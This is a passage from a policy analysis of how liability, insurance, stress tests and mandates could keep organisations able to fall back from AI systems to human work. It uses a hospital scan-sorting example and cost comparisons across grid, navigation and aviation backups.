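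**Liability** could in principle close the gap completely. American courts often use a formula named after the judge Learned Hand, under which a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. The hospital would be negligent not to pay for the practice, because $31,000 is less than 0.5 × $80,000, or $40,000. But patients may not know that a delay harmed them, or may be unable to prove it. If they recover only a quarter of their losses, claims cost the hospital $10,000 a year. Adding its own loss of $10,000 brings the total to $20,000, which is still less than the cost of the practice. Patients would have to recover just over half of their losses for the practice to save the hospital money.

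Firms may also shift blame to an employee, whom Htin calls a "liability sponge". Htin cites the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Liability can also give firms more reason to follow voluntary guidance. Htin notes that a Texas law protects AI developers who follow NIST's framework or another nationally recognised one. However, if courts accept paperwork as evidence of compliance, this protection could reward firms for good documents.

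**Insurance** encourages a hospital to keep a fallback only if the premium depends on it. An insurer that covers both the hospital's own loss and the claims against it expects to pay $20,000 a year. It could offer a discount of up to that amount to a hospital that passes a drill, but even the full discount is $11,000 less than the practice costs, because nobody claims for the rest of the harm. If the premium is the same with or without a fallback, insurance removes the hospital's remaining financial reason to have one. Nineteenth-century steam boiler insurers dealt with this problem by sending their own inspectors, and AI insurers could similarly ask to see drill results. They could also compare failures across many customers, as Htin suggests, to spot patterns that individual firms miss or hide.

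In a **stress test**, a supervisor puts many firms through the same difficult scenario, which can reveal that several of them rely on the same supplier. The ECB has used one alongside inspections to check banks' resilience to cyberattacks. All 109 banks in the 2024 test answered a questionnaire, but only 28 had to actually recover their systems. Someone still has to make banks fix the weaknesses a test finds. In 2026 the ECB told banks to prioritize any findings from the 2024 test that they had not yet resolved, according to ADVISORI's *ECB requires action plan on AI-enabled cyber threats by 31 October 2026*.

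### What fallback has cost

Two further programmes give context for the cost of fallback. The US Hospital Preparedness Program helps hospitals and their partners plan for emergencies of all kinds, and Congress gave it about $305 million for the 2023 fiscal year. In aviation, a 2013 FAA rule goes beyond the recent-experience requirements for pilots by making US airlines give them simulator training in hand flying. This includes slow flight and flying without reliable airspeed readings, which the 747 pilots struggled to do. The FAA estimated that the rule, which also covers other training, would cost airlines $274–354 million in total and bring benefits of $689 million.

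| Fallback | Year | Cost | Shared among | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM's black-start units | 2025 | $50.9 million | 67 million people | $0.76 a person |
| British positioning, navigation and timing programme | 2025–2030 | £90 million a year | About 69 million people | £1.30 a person a year |
| US Loran-C signals, expected saving from closure | 2010 | $38 million a year | About 309 million people | $0.12 a person a year |
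| US Hospital Preparedness Program | Fiscal 2023 | $305 million | About 6,100 hospitals | $50,000 a hospital |
| US airline pilot training rule | 2013 estimate | $274–354 million in total | All airlines under the rule | Not calculated |
| Practice for 25 scan sorters | Illustrative | $31,000 a year | About 117,000 scans a year | $0.27 a scan |

These costs are not directly comparable. The Loran figure excludes what users paid for receivers, and the scan figure excludes instructors' time. The hospital programme has to cover floods and epidemics as well as computer failures, and some of its money goes to organisations other than hospitals. If a hospital did receive $50,000 from it, practice for the sorters alone would use more than 60% of that money.

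The grid and navigation backups cost little per person because millions of people share them. An individual hospital or bank can't spread its backup costs as widely, but those costs may still be small compared with its technology spending. The average large bank in the ECB's data spent about €84 million a year on outsourced technology services, and 1% of that would provide €840,000 a year for testing its exit plans.

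### Objections to requiring fallback

A mandate makes AI more expensive, so some organisations will adopt it later or not at all. In the two-period example used earlier, the organisation would buy standby for its own benefit only if the chance that the AI would prove unsuitable exceeded about 5.5%. If being unable to go back also cost other people 60, standby would be worthwhile for society once the chance exceeded about 2.6%. A mandate therefore helps when the chance is between 2.6% and 5.5%, and wastes money when it is below 2.6%. Nobody can estimate these chances so precisely, so it is safer to limit mandates to services whose failure would seriously harm outsiders, such as emergency care and payments.

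Mandates can also preserve worse methods. If a law required hospitals to keep paper forms, they would have to maintain them even after finding a better fallback. Great Britain's rule for restarting its grid avoids this by specifying how much electricity demand must be restored and by when, but not how. A rule for hospitals could likewise set a service target and let each hospital choose its fallback. That choice is essential for work that people can't do without AI. Such a rule is harder to enforce, because an inspector can count paper forms in minutes but has to watch a drill to find out whether radiologists see urgent scans within 40 minutes.

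Small organisations have the strongest complaint about fallback requirements. If a written plan and a yearly drill cost $20,000 regardless of size, that is 0.5% of a $4 million departmental budget but 10% of a small clinic's $200,000 budget. EU lawmakers have accepted similar arguments. They postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties partly because compliance was proving more burdensome than expected. In the same regulation, they replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning, citing the burden on smaller firms in particular. DORA exempts the smallest firms from the requirement to adopt a strategy on technology suppliers.

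Exempting small organisations from fallback requirements is risky if they all use the same product. If 200 exempt clinics lose the same AI on the same day, their patients may overwhelm the nearest hospitals. A regional health authority could pay for a shared plan and drill, which would cost each clinic far less than preparing its own. The plan would need enough standby staff to cover many clinics at once.

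Other critics worry that voluntary fallback won't last. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition will push organisations to replace people with AI, because those that hold back will lose out. The model by Singh and colleagues described earlier gives a reason for this worry even without competition, since a firm acting in its own interest may stop maintaining its workers' skills after a modest improvement in the AI.

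A mandate removes the competitive disadvantage of paying for standby capacity if every competitor has to pay too. It doesn't help against foreign firms outside the law's reach, and governments can weaken it under the same competitive pressure, as the postponement of the AI Act's duties shows. Hospitals compete less on price than call centres do, so they may keep a voluntary fallback for longer. But a hospital short of money has much the same temptation to drop its fallback, and unless someone outside checks its drills, patients may not learn that the fallback is gone until they need it.
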